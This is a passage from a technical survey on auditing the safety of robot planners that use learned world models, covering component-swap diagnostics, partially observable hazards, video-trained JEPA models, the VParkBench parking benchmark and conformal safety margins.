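The tests so far keep the plan fixed. The auditor can also let the planner search again using the simulator instead of its dynamics model, but keep its learned cost. This takes about as much computing as replaying every candidate plan, but it shows how much better the planner would behave with perfect predictions.

*V-OCBF* (2025) includes a safety test of this kind, with a filter for a simulated ground vehicle. Over 500 episodes, 98.28% were safe with learned dynamics and 99.52% with the true dynamics. With a dynamics model trained for only a quarter of the usual time, 96.32% were safe. Errors in the dynamics model therefore explain most of the unsafe episodes in the standard version, but about 0.5% of episodes were unsafe even with the true dynamics.

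Perfect dynamics can also make little difference. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a planner the true dynamics on two tasks, with 600 episodes each. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube task but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on a task with two rooms, a drop small enough to be chance. Most of the remaining failures came from the search. In 127 of 139 failures on the cube task and 86 of 87 on the two-room task, the planner's final candidates included no successful plan at either point where the researchers checked. When there was a successful plan, they report, the learned cost almost always ranked one first. This is weak evidence that the cost ranks plans well, because about 94% of the candidates in those cases were successful.

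Jia and colleagues detect search failures more quickly by scoring a plan known to work with the planner's cost function. If its cost is lower than that of every plan the planner tried, the search failed, because the planner would have chosen this plan if it had found it. This was true of 29 of 34 failures with one world model on PushT, and of none of 67 on Metaworld. In a safety audit, the known plan could be any replayed plan that reached the goal without a violation.

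A planner's objective is sometimes a poor guide to distant goals. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and found that neither the model's predictions nor its training caused the drop. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the world model with the real simulator to separate the effects of the objective from prediction error. They conclude that the model's guidance is useful only for targets near the end of its imagined future.

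### Tracing one gap

The sample log record included a plan with a predicted cost of 0.015 and a true cost of 7, so the gap was 6.985. Suppose the auditor scores the same plan in four ways, again with invented numbers:

| | Learned cost model | Simulator's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined future | 0.015 | 0 |
| True future | 6.3 | 7 |

Replacing the imagined future with the true one closes 90% of the gap. Applying the simulator's rule to the imagined future closes none of it, because the imagined robot never enters the hazard. The cost model's prediction for the true future is slightly too low, by 0.7, but this isn't the main problem.

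The imagined future could be wrong because of an error in the dynamics model or because it started from a bad latent state. A probe applied to the starting latent state places the hazard 15 cm to the left of its true position, although the probe is usually accurate to within 2 cm. A separate network trained on images locates the hazard to within 1 cm, so the hazard was visible to the camera. The auditor then notices that the hazard is in a shadow.

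To confirm the cause, the auditor re-renders the recent images with even lighting, encodes them, and runs the same 15 actions through the world model. The physical state hasn't changed, but the predicted cost is now 6.1. The dynamics model works well from a correct starting point, so the fix is to train the encoder on more scenes with shadows.

Zeng and colleagues made a similar swap with LeWorldModel. Changing only the appearance of a scene caused an episode to fail. Restoring the original appearance for the first planning decision, with everything else unchanged, made it succeed.

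One traced gap is an anecdote. Tracing 50 missed violations would show which cause is most common, and so which repair to try first.

### When the sensors lack the information

In the shadow example, the camera showed the hazard and the encoder misplaced it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when the camera doesn't capture the information the robot needs. They call it an estimation gap when the robot can't determine from its observations whether it is breaking a constraint now, and a prediction gap when it can detect a violation once it happens but can't reliably predict it. They tested both on a real robot arm.

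#### Heating wax

The arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A colour camera can show that the wax has melted, but it can't measure temperature. The safety labels came from an infrared camera, which can.

The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared, using 180 recordings in which a person moved the arm up and down. Each model had a safety filter, which watched a simple controller that just left the pan on the plate. The filter estimated a safety value for each action:

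Q(z, a) = min{ r, max Q(z′, a′) }

Here z is the latent state, a is the action, and r is the current safety margin, which is negative when the wax is too hot. The maximum is over the next action a′ from the next latent state z′. Q is the worst margin the robot will reach if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. When Q fell to the threshold or below, a fallback policy took over and chose the action with the highest Q, which should have been to lift the pan.

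The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared, but failed in 17 of 20 with colour images alone.

The colour-only filter often detected the danger early and intervened while the wax was still well below the limit, but its fallback policy left the pan on the plate. When the researchers ran a recording of the arm lifting the pan through the colour-only model, the model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating, so the filter had no basis for choosing to lift the pan.

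In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot circle, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the circle, where the damage kept getting worse without showing in the image. With infrared, the vehicle accelerated out in time.

#### Pouring rice

For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a violation. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full, while a touch sensor on the robot's finger gave some indication of whether it was. The researchers trained a colour-only model and a colour-and-touch model on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

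The arm then poured from a full bottle 50 times, without any filter to stop it. Before each movement, the model simulated a block of 16 actions (an action chunk) and predicted the highest chance of a spill during it. The colour-only model put that chance below 20% for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The colour-and-touch model did so for only one.

This result means the true-future test can mislead the auditor. No dynamics model can determine from a colour image whether an opaque bottle is full. But the colour-only model can recognise a spill in a real image, so encoding the true future would largely correct its prediction and make the dynamics model seem to be the source of the error. The true future contains information that the robot didn't have when it made the prediction, so the auditor also needs to repeat the prediction with better starting information.

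#### Measuring what the observations reveal

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each problem. For estimation gaps, they use mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the situation is safe before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, so they train a simple probe to predict the label from the encoded observation. If Q(Y | X) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label, then:

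I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log Q(Y | X) ]

Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
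| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

In the wax task, the colour camera removes only 22% of the uncertainty, although its 87% accuracy makes it look adequate. These results are based on little data, since the researchers had 40 recordings for this test and kept a tenth of them for the final evaluation.

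The probe reads the encoder's output, so a low score can mean either that the sensor didn't capture the information or that the encoder dropped it. Training a larger network on the raw images would help tell these two cases apart.

The score also does not measure prediction gaps. In the rice task, touch removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, while colour removed 96%, but the robot needed touch to predict a spill.

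To test for prediction gaps, the researchers gave each model three steps of real history, had it predict the next 16, and checked whether it classified the outcomes correctly. In the wax task, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of all cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. Their missed-violation rates were similar, at about 18% and 20%. An auditor who checked only missed violations would have found no problem with the colour-only model, whose robot left the pan on the plate.

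The diagnostic was less informative for rice. Over all cases, the colour-only and colour-and-touch models each missed about 6% of violations, although they had behaved very differently with a full bottle. One likely reason is that many of the test cases were easy, such as those in which rice was already on the plate. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right 75% of the time. Comparing models on the cases where they disagree is a good way to detect a difference that is hard to see when easy cases are included.

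#### What the remedies cost

For the wax task, the researchers trained another model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The robot using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The colour images contained little information about the temperature, with a mutual-information score of 0.15, so the robot had learned that lifting helps but not when to do it. The average brightness of the wax in the infrared image was 0.52 when its filter intervened, compared with 0.70 for the model that received infrared images and a limit of 0.75. The brightness at intervention also varied about three times as much between trials.

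For the rice task, they left the model alone and lowered the predicted spill probability at which the controller would stop the pour. They used conformal prediction to set this threshold from the 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through no more than about 12% of spills. It came out at 0.24 for the colour-and-touch model and 0.02 for the colour-only model. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each model:

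| Model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two controllers were equally safe with a full bottle, and both were close to the target. But the colour-only controller had become safe mostly by refusing to pour. It refused 82% of the harmless pours, and its refusal rates for full and empty bottles were so similar that it was hardly distinguishing between them.

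*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains why this can happen to any filter. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter can't distinguish them, so it can block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too. Of three designs, the one with its own encoder trained for safety blocked the fewest safe actions.

Giving the filter the true physical state shows how much worse it performs when it has to use the latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) makes this comparison in a simulated driving task, using the same learning method for both versions. The filter with camera images kept the robot safe from 240 of 250 starting states, and the one with the true state did so from 246, so the images and latent state lost little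 of the information the filter needed for that task.

### When errors interact

Swaps give a clear answer when one part is responsible for most of the gap. They can mislead when several parts are wrong.

Suppose the dynamics model predicts a path that misses the hazard, and the cost model would fail to detect the hazard even on the true path. The true cost is 7, and the predicted cost is 0. Swapping in the true path leaves the predicted cost at 0, and so does swapping in the simulator's cost rule while keeping the predicted path. Only making both swaps together gives 7. An auditor who tried them one at a time might conclude that both parts were fine. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) recommends treating a swap that doesn't improve the prediction as unresolved, because a later part may be hiding the benefit of the repair.

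When a failure needs two errors at once, fixing either one removes the whole failure, so each appears fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which studies failures of language-model agents, handles this with Shapley values. These average the effect of fixing each part over every possible order of repairs.

In the traced gap, replacing the future first adds 6.285 to the predicted cost, and replacing the cost model second adds 0.7. In the other order, replacing the cost model adds −0.015 and replacing the future adds 7. The averages are 6.64 for the imagined future and 0.34 for the cost model, which add up to the full gap of 6.985. In the example where neither swap works alone, averaging assigns 3.5 to each part. That split is fair, but it doesn't show that fixing only one part would achieve nothing, so the full table of four costs is worth publishing too.

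Errors can also cancel out. A dynamics model that wrongly predicts that the robot will drift towards hazards could make up for a cost model that scores them too low. Fixing only the dynamics model would then make the planner less safe. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting the world model's share of the loss be negative, since a wrong prediction can accidentally help a limited planner.

When parts of a system were trained together, it is especially hard to tell which one caused an error. Kim and colleagues trained their spill detector on futures imagined by the world model. Real images could differ from the ones it was trained on, so testing it on true futures might make it seem worse than it is in normal use. They also couldn't determine whether learning to reconstruct infrared images had improved the latent state or the dynamics model, because the training changed both.

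In cases like these, Wang and colleagues would leave the cause unresolved or list several candidates. For the wax robot, the candidates would be the latent state and the dynamics model, and the next experiment would be to retrain one with the other frozen.

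## Extending the testbed to world models trained on video

SafeDreamer learned its cost model from costs supplied by the simulator. Many newer world models learn from recorded video and receive no cost or reward. They predict how the latent state of a camera image will change when the robot acts, and their planners search for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a picture of the goal. Most follow LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the model predicts the encoding of the next image instead of its pixels.

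Planners that use world models trained on video don't predict cost, so someone must add a cost prediction before an auditor can compare it with the true cost. The simulator's images, data, goals and timing usually need changes too.

### Planners that aim for a goal image

Meta trained V-JEPA 2-AC in two stages. The first produced V-JEPA 2, which Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents as a model that robots can use to plan with unfamiliar objects in new places. Its encoder learned by predicting missing parts of clips from more than a million hours of video without action labels. In the second stage, Meta froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video with recorded actions, meaning how far the gripper moved, turned, and opened or closed between frames a quarter of a second apart.

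V-JEPA 2-AC plans by encoding a goal image and searching for actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that encoding. In one published setup, the search took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card and looked only one action ahead. The researchers also limited each action to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the training data, so a safety check inside that planner would cover only about the next 13 centimetres of movement.

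*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scaled up this approach with a newer version of the encoder. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, from 12 types of robot. The planner uses a single image of the final scene and takes several seconds per plan on multiple graphics processors.

Their experiments in simulated kitchens suggest that handling obstacles takes much more training than reaching for things. The ability to move the arm to a target emerged at around 10²⁰ training operations, while the ability to get round a kitchen appliance rose sharply at around 10²¹ and levelled off at around 10²². A model could therefore do well on simple reaching tasks while its predictions about obstacles were still poor.

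*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) froze DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on a large collection of still images, and trained a predictor on recorded trajectories from each task. DINOv2 represents each small patch of the image with a separate set of numbers, which preserves information about where things are. On PushT, the planner succeeded in 90% of trials when it used these patch representations and in 44% when it used a single summary of the whole image.

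*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains its encoder and predictor together, without a pretrained encoder, on 10,000 to 20,000 episodes per task. The model has only 15 million parameters and summarises each image in 192 numbers.

| | Encoder's pretraining | Data with actions | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over a million hours of video | Under 62 hours from one type of arm | 16 seconds per action |
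| RoboJEPA | Video (V-JEPA 2.1 encoder) | 6,692 hours from 12 types of robot | Several seconds per plan |
| DINO-WM | About 142 million images | Recorded trajectories from each task | Up to 48 times LeWorldModel's |
| LeWorldModel | None | 10,000 to 20,000 episodes per task | Under one second per plan |

The times come from different hardware and search settings, so they are only a rough guide to how long an audit would take.

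In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder of a newer LeWorldModel variant so that a small network could recover the measured physical state from consecutive latent states, which makes the latent state more useful to an auditor. The variant reached 87% success on a cube task, compared with the 74% that Maes and colleagues had reported for LeWorldModel. The same method could include hazard positions in the physical state, but recordings from a real robot rarely contain them.

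### Adding a safety cost

DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA score a plan by its last imagined state:

distance to goal = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖

Here ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and z_g is the encoding of the goal image. A path through the wet patch scores as well as a path round it if both end in the same place. Some accidents do worsen the score. If the goal image shows a vase standing upright, a plan that knocks the vase over should end further from the goal. But driving across a painted hazard zone doesn't affect the score, because it leaves no trace in the final image.

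The usual remedy is to train a probe that reads a safety label from the latent state, then apply it to every imagined step:

score = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖ + λ Σ q(ẑ_h)

Here q(ẑ_h) is the probe's predicted probability of a violation during step h, λ sets the size of the penalty, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest score. The distance has no physical units, so λ has no natural value. The planner can instead reject every plan in which q exceeds a limit at any step. Either way, the audit tests the world model and the probe together.

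These predictors always return the same future for a given plan, so running one many times on that plan can't be used to estimate the probability of a violation.

A single predicted future can also hide a risk. Suppose a movement spills a cup in 30% of cases, for reasons the camera can't show. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel are trained to minimise squared error, so their best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. That average lies 30% of the way from "no spill" to "spill" and may not look like either. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA minimise absolute error, so their best prediction is the median of each number in the latent state. With only these two outcomes, every median is the "no spill" value. The probe would then be given a future with no spill, even if the model were as accurate as its training objective allows. Giving the probe the starting latent state and the planned actions too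 may help it detect some of the missed risk.

### Changes to the testbed

#### Images that resemble the training video

An encoder trained on real video may encode a plain simulated scene badly. The audit would then find errors caused by the graphics that wouldn't occur on a real robot. It could also miss errors that only occur with real images, such as those caused by reflections.

An auditor can measure the model's prediction error on robot video it didn't train on, then in the simulator. The two errors won't match exactly, but a much larger error in the simulator suggests that the simulated images are too unfamiliar to the model. RoboJEPA has an advantage because its training data include 482 hours from RoboCasa, the kitchen simulator in which Zholus and colleagues tested it. For other models, the auditor may need a scene reconstructed from real video.

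V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base is often out of view. Its developers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. An auditor should start from a similar position and treat other positions as a separate test.

#### A violation label for every frame

Training the probe requires latent states labeled safe or unsafe, and ordinary robot recordings don't include these labels. A simulator can supply them by applying the violation rule to its physical state and saving the result with each image. If it also saves the distance to the nearest hazard, the auditor can train a probe to predict clearance.

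A learned video model usually can't replace the simulator in this role. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models. Only 6 of the models let a program query the state of individual objects or their physical parameters at runtime.

#### Recordings that include actions and failures

This stage requires video paired with actions, because the predictor must learn which action led to which change. Zhou and colleagues also caution that the recordings must cover a wide enough range of states and actions.

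Expert demonstrations contain few collisions. A predictor trained without any may show the gripper passing through a bottle or stopping beside it. Recordings of failed tasks don't necessarily help, because a robot can fail to pick up a cup without hitting anything. The auditor can collect more useful data by adding noise to a competent controller near hazards, or by restoring a saved state and trying both a safe and an unsafe action from it.

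For robots whose actions are changes in position, RoboJEPA computes the arm's next position by adding the action to the current one. This calculation is wrong when the arm hits something, such as a shelf, and doesn't move as commanded. The predicted images might still show the arm stopping, but checking this requires replays that include collisions.

#### Separate data for training, calibration and testing

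The world model and the probe can learn from the same recordings. The auditor needs a second set to choose the probe's threshold or error margin, and a third for the final test. Each layout should appear in only one set, because neighbouring frames from one episode are almost identical.

Results on VParkBench, a parking benchmark that the JEPA-Shield team (Kim and colleagues) introduced in November 2026, show why this is needed. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter NVIDIA robot policy on the car-parking task. It parked successfully in every replay of its training episodes but in only 15.6% of new scenarios, and 77.1% of the new runs were unsafe. An audit that used only training layouts would have missed these failures.

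If a world model was pretrained on a million hours of internet video, it is hard to rule out that the video included footage of a popular simulator. Newly generated layouts and textures are therefore safer for testing than published ones.

#### Hazards that are small, hidden or invisible

A latent state can lose small objects even when they are clearly visible. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SLIM, in which a small disc moves around and pushes small objects into coloured zones. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of trials on PushT but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM, although a hand-written controller with access to the true state could solve most of the tasks.

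The failure was in the encoder, since probes couldn't recover the position of the disc or the objects from the latent state. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on PushT, so the model could leave out the moving parts with little increase in its prediction error. Doubling the objects' radius did not help, but changing the simulation so that actions affected more of the image raised success from 0.5% to 53%.

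The researchers repaired the encoder by training a small network alongside it to infer the robot's action from consecutive latent states. This forced the latent state to keep information about whatever the action changed, and the success rate rose to 35%. The repair may not help the encoder represent a wet patch on the floor, because the robot's actions don't change the patch. A planner could pass every test of pushing and reaching even if its latent state contained no information about the patch.

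The auditor can keep the physics and the plans fixed and change only how the hazard looks. If the camera covers four metres of floor in an image 224 pixels wide, a puddle 10 centimetres across is about 6 pixels wide and fills 0.05% of the image. Repeating the audit with larger puddles shows the size at which the missed-violation rate becomes acceptable.

The testbed should test colour separately. Maes and colleagues measured how far LeWorldModel's predictions differed from what happened when an object suddenly jumped or changed colour. Jumps clearly increased the error on all three tasks, while colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Weak sensitivity to colour is mostly desirable for a planner, but a hazard zone may differ from the safe floor only in colour.

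Hidden hazards, such as a puddle behind a shelf, are visible from some positions but not others. They test whether the model retains information from earlier frames. LeWorldModel uses at most three past frames on the published tasks, so it is unlikely to retain information about a hazard that left the view several seconds ago.

Some hazards never show up in a colour image, such as the hot wax that Kim and colleagues (not the JEPA-Shield team) used in their tests. Including a few of these would help check the data. A probe should score no better than chance on an invisible hazard that the simulator places at random. If it does better, the hazard probably tends to appear near something visible, such as a wall, and the probe has learned to detect the wall.

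#### Goals without a picture

A goal image requires someone to produce the final scene before the robot starts. Zholus and colleagues made theirs by running the real arm through a set movement and placing the object in its grip by hand. A delivery robot sent to a new address usually won't have a photograph of itself there. An audit that relies on goal images therefore gives the planner information it may not have when deployed.

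In a simulator, the goal can be a position and heading relative to the robot. To compute how close each plan gets to that goal, the planner needs a second probe that estimates the robot's movement from the imagined latent states.

A goal can also be given as a sentence. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn an instruction into a goal in latent space, leaving the world model unchanged. On navigation tasks, instructions succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 100% for goal images. On pushing tasks, a single sentence worked about a fifth as often as a goal image. The auditor should log the robot's intended destination, because a robot that misreads the instruction may drive safely to the wrong place or pass hazards that the test wasn't designed to cover.

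#### Matching time steps

The world model usually predicts less often than the simulator updates. LeWorldModel, for example, makes one prediction for every five simulator steps. As with the cost log, checking only at the end of each interval can miss a violation, so each frame's label should cover every simulator step since the previous frame.

In VParkBench, vehicles move at up to 1.5 metres per second and the world models predict once every 0.2 seconds. A car can therefore travel up to 30 centimetres between predictions, which is enough to clip the corner of a parked vehicle.

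Models also differ in how often they replan. SafeDreamer replans after each action, while Maes and colleagues let the robot carry out all 25 simulator steps of a plan before replanning. Replanning less often leaves the planner fewer chances to use new images to correct a mistake, so two planners with equally accurate predictions can have different violation rates.

A simulator normally pauses while the planner runs. This makes little difference when obstacles are fixed and the robot stops between actions. If a person or another robot is moving nearby, the simulator should keep running for the 16 seconds that V-JEPA 2-AC needs to plan.

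#### Testing the probe on true frames first

The true-future test used on cost models also works on a probe. The auditor first applies the probe to the encoded true images, then to the imagined latent states.

Suppose 200 plans lead to a violation, and the probe misses 10 of them (5%) when given true frames but 70 (35%) when given imagined ones. Most of the misses then come from errors in the predictions. If the probe had also missed 70 with true frames, the auditor would look at the encoder and the probe first. On SLIM, the probes failed on true frames, so a better predictor alone could not have fixed the planner.

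The auditor should also train a copy of the probe on shuffled labels. If this copy does better than chance on the test set, the training and test sets probably share layouts or episodes.

A planner can still fail when its world model passes this check. On a simple two-room task, probes could read the robot's position from LeWorldModel's latent state almost perfectly. Its planner still reached the goal less often than an older model's planner did, even though the older model's latent state was no more informative.

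### VParkBench as a worked case

VParkBench already includes several of these changes. A vehicle has to park using overhead colour images, without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. In the tractor-trailer setting, it must also avoid jackknifing, where the trailer folds too far towards the tractor.

The third setting uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a real place as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour fitted to a video and can then render it from other viewpoints. Kim and colleagues reconstructed a real car park this way and added vehicles whose positions follow the simulated physics, so the images are realistic and the true state is still known.

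| | Car | Tractor-trailer | Reconstructed car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Simple shapes | Simple shapes | Photorealistic |
| Parking places | 16 spaces | 40 bays in 20 pairs | 12 spaces |
| Violations | Collision, leaving the area | Collision, leaving the area, jackknifing | Collision, leaving the area |
| Training episodes | About 12,400 | About 12,400 | About 13,000 |
| Test scenarios | 96 | 96 | 96 |

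Each training episode has images, controls and physical states. The simulator also computes a map of the unsafe areas and the smallest clearance for each episode. The 96 test scenarios in each setting use goals and layouts that are not in the training data. Half require forward parking and half reversing, with other vehicles on one or both sides.

The results use the three outcomes described earlier: success, unsafe and safe failure. To succeed, the vehicle must end within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of the target. Both parts of the tractor-trailer must have the right heading.

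#### Results for goal images

Kim and colleagues first gave LeWorldModel an image of the goal and varied the distance to it. At 1.0 to 1.2 metres, the model succeeded in 100% of car and tractor-trailer trials and 96.9% of trials in the reconstructed car park. Its success rate fell to between 30.2% and 33.3% at 2.4 metres, and to between 0% and 20.8% at 4 metres.

The routes differed across the three distances, so distance may not explain the whole drop. This test also judged success partly by the planner's own measure, the latent-space distance between the final image and the goal image. A vehicle could score well on that measure and still be badly parked.

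The main benchmark avoids this problem by using the physical criteria, and its goals are much further away, at 6.8 to 11.8 metres. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM never succeeded in the car or tractor-trailer settings. In the reconstructed car park, LeWorldModel succeeded in 1.0% of episodes and DINO-WM in 6.3%. Like SafeDreamer in the maze, these planners succeed too rarely to be good subjects for a safety audit.

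#### Results with a clearance probe

A more informative comparison uses LeWorldModel with a probe that predicts the smallest clearance from obstacles. The planner adds a large penalty to any plan whose predicted clearance is below zero.

| Setting | Success | Unsafe | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 34.4% |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| Reconstructed car park | 57.3% | 12.5% | 30.2% |

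The planner was unsafe in 87 of 288 episodes, even though it had a safety prediction for each plan. The team's full method, JEPA-Shield, adds calibrated error margins and a backup manoeuvre, and it had no violations in the same scenarios.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the probe was not enough. Errors in the imagined future and in the probe can make a dangerous plan look safe. The penalty is also finite, so the planner can choose a plan that it predicts will hit something if the alternatives score worse. The outcome table can't separate these explanations, but an auditor could do so by logging the predicted clearance of each chosen plan and replaying the plan to measure the true clearance. If the predicted clearance was positive and the true clearance was negative, the prediction was wrong. If both were negative, the planner chose the plan despite correctly predicting a collision.

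The clearance probe was trained to predict distance from obstacles, not the angle between tractor and trailer. In one tractor-trailer example, the planner folded the trailer too far after 5.7 seconds. The benchmark counts both jackknifing and collisions as "unsafe", so we can't tell how many of the 40 unsafe tractor-trailer episodes involved jackknifing.

The reconstructed car park covers a smaller area and requires different manoeuvres, so its lower unsafe rate doesn't show that realistic images made planning safer. With 12 unsafe episodes out of 96, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 7% to 21%.

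#### What the benchmark leaves out

The overhead camera removes one of the hardest parts of parking because it keeps every vehicle in view, whereas a camera on the car would lose sight of whatever was behind neighbouring vehicles. The obstacles also stay still, so no pedestrians step out and no other cars pull away. Steering and speed commands take effect immediately, which rules out the late braking that causes some execution errors on real vehicles.

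An auditor could test hidden hazards by moving the camera to the vehicle, and test execution by delaying the commands by a tenth of a second. Kim and colleagues plan to release the dataset and the code that generates it after a legal review.

The benchmark's world models also learned their dynamics from thousands of episodes of the same parking tasks. LeWorldModel had no other training, and DINO-WM's only other training was on still images. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model trained on internet video and then on a small amount of robot data.

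### Models pretrained on internet video

No audit published by early December 2026 appears to compare predicted safety with true violations for a planner built on a world model trained on video. The closest work is RoboJEPA's evaluation, which covers more than 50,000 episodes across real and simulated robots. Its obstacle task puts a kitchen appliance between the arm and the target, which would suit a safety audit, but Zholus and colleagues report the results as reward. For models with fewer than 300 million parameters, the reward stayed at around 0.3 because the arm got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. The reward alone doesn't show whether the arm stopped short of the appliance or pushed against it.

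Most of the parts for an audit already exist. The team released RoboJEPA's checkpoints and its code for running robots, and the model has trained on images from RoboCasa. An auditor would need to write a contact rule for the appliance, save a label for every frame, and train a probe on kitchens not used in the test. The planner could then use the probe's output as its predicted cost, and the auditor could replay the planner's chosen and rejected plans, along with random ones, as with SafeDreamer. The random plans should stay within the range of movements the planner searches, because larger movements would test predictions it never uses.

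Planning time limits how many episodes such an audit can include. At V-JEPA 2-AC's speed of 16 seconds per action, an 18-action pick-and-place episode takes nearly 5 minutes of planning. Running 96 episodes would take about 8 hours on one graphics card. The 2,995 violation-free episodes needed to put a 0.1% upper bound on the violation rate would take about 10 days, not counting replays.

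## Testing planners that add calibrated safety margins

The clearance probe on VParkBench gave the planner one number per plan, with no estimate of its error. Some newer planners add a margin for error, sized to give a stated probability, such as 95%, that the vehicle will stay within a predicted region. An auditor can test that probability by replaying plans and counting how often the vehicle leaves the region.

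### How split conformal prediction sets a margin

These planners usually get their margins from conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. It takes a trained model and a calibration set, which is a set of cases that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score that rises with the size of the model's error. If there are n scores and the user will accept a miss rate of α, the margin is:

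q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a world model predicts where a robot will be in two seconds, and 19 calibration runs give these errors in centimetres, in order of size:

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 11, 19

For a miss rate of 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 11 cm. The planner draws a circle with a radius of 11 cm around each new prediction and rejects any plan whose circle touches a hazard.

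This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds 11 cm only if it is one of the two largest, which has a 10% chance. This holds regardless of how good the model is or how its errors are distributed, although a bad model gets a wide margin. The margin is infinite if there are too few cases, which means fewer than 19 for a miss rate of 5%.

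The 90% coverage (the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the margin) is an average over situations, so it can hide a dangerous pattern. If a tenth of the cases are narrow gaps and the rest are open space, a margin that always fails in the gaps and always holds elsewhere still has 90% coverage.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a margin computed from one set may cover more or less than the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, such a margin typically covers between 88% and 92% of new cases. Coverage varies much more with smaller sets.

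### Why a planner can break the guarantee

The ranking argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any particular order. This assumption is reasonable if the calibration runs and the new run come from the same robot doing the same things in the same kinds of places. A planner that chooses its own actions can violate the assumption in several ways.

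The planner may act differently from whoever recorded the calibration data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much this can matter, using a released DINO-WM model and 192 recorded movements of a real Franka robot arm. The model's errors tended to increase with the size of the movement (correlation 0.80). They calibrated a 90% margin on samples that favoured small movements and tested it on samples that favoured large ones.

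Coverage was 90.2% when there was no difference between the samples. It fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0% as the difference increased, even though the model, robot and physics stayed the same.

The planner's search can make the margins even less reliable. Suppose 100 candidate plans all clip an obstacle, and each has an independent 95% chance that its margin contains the true path. About 95 of the margins will contain the true path, so they will touch the obstacle and the planner will reject those plans. Only the other five or so, whose margins miss the true path, can look safe. Coverage is therefore 95% over all the candidates but 0% over any the planner accepts.

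If an auditor finds too many misses and widens the margin, the planner takes different routes, and the errors measured during calibration may not represent the errors on those routes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee for this reason.

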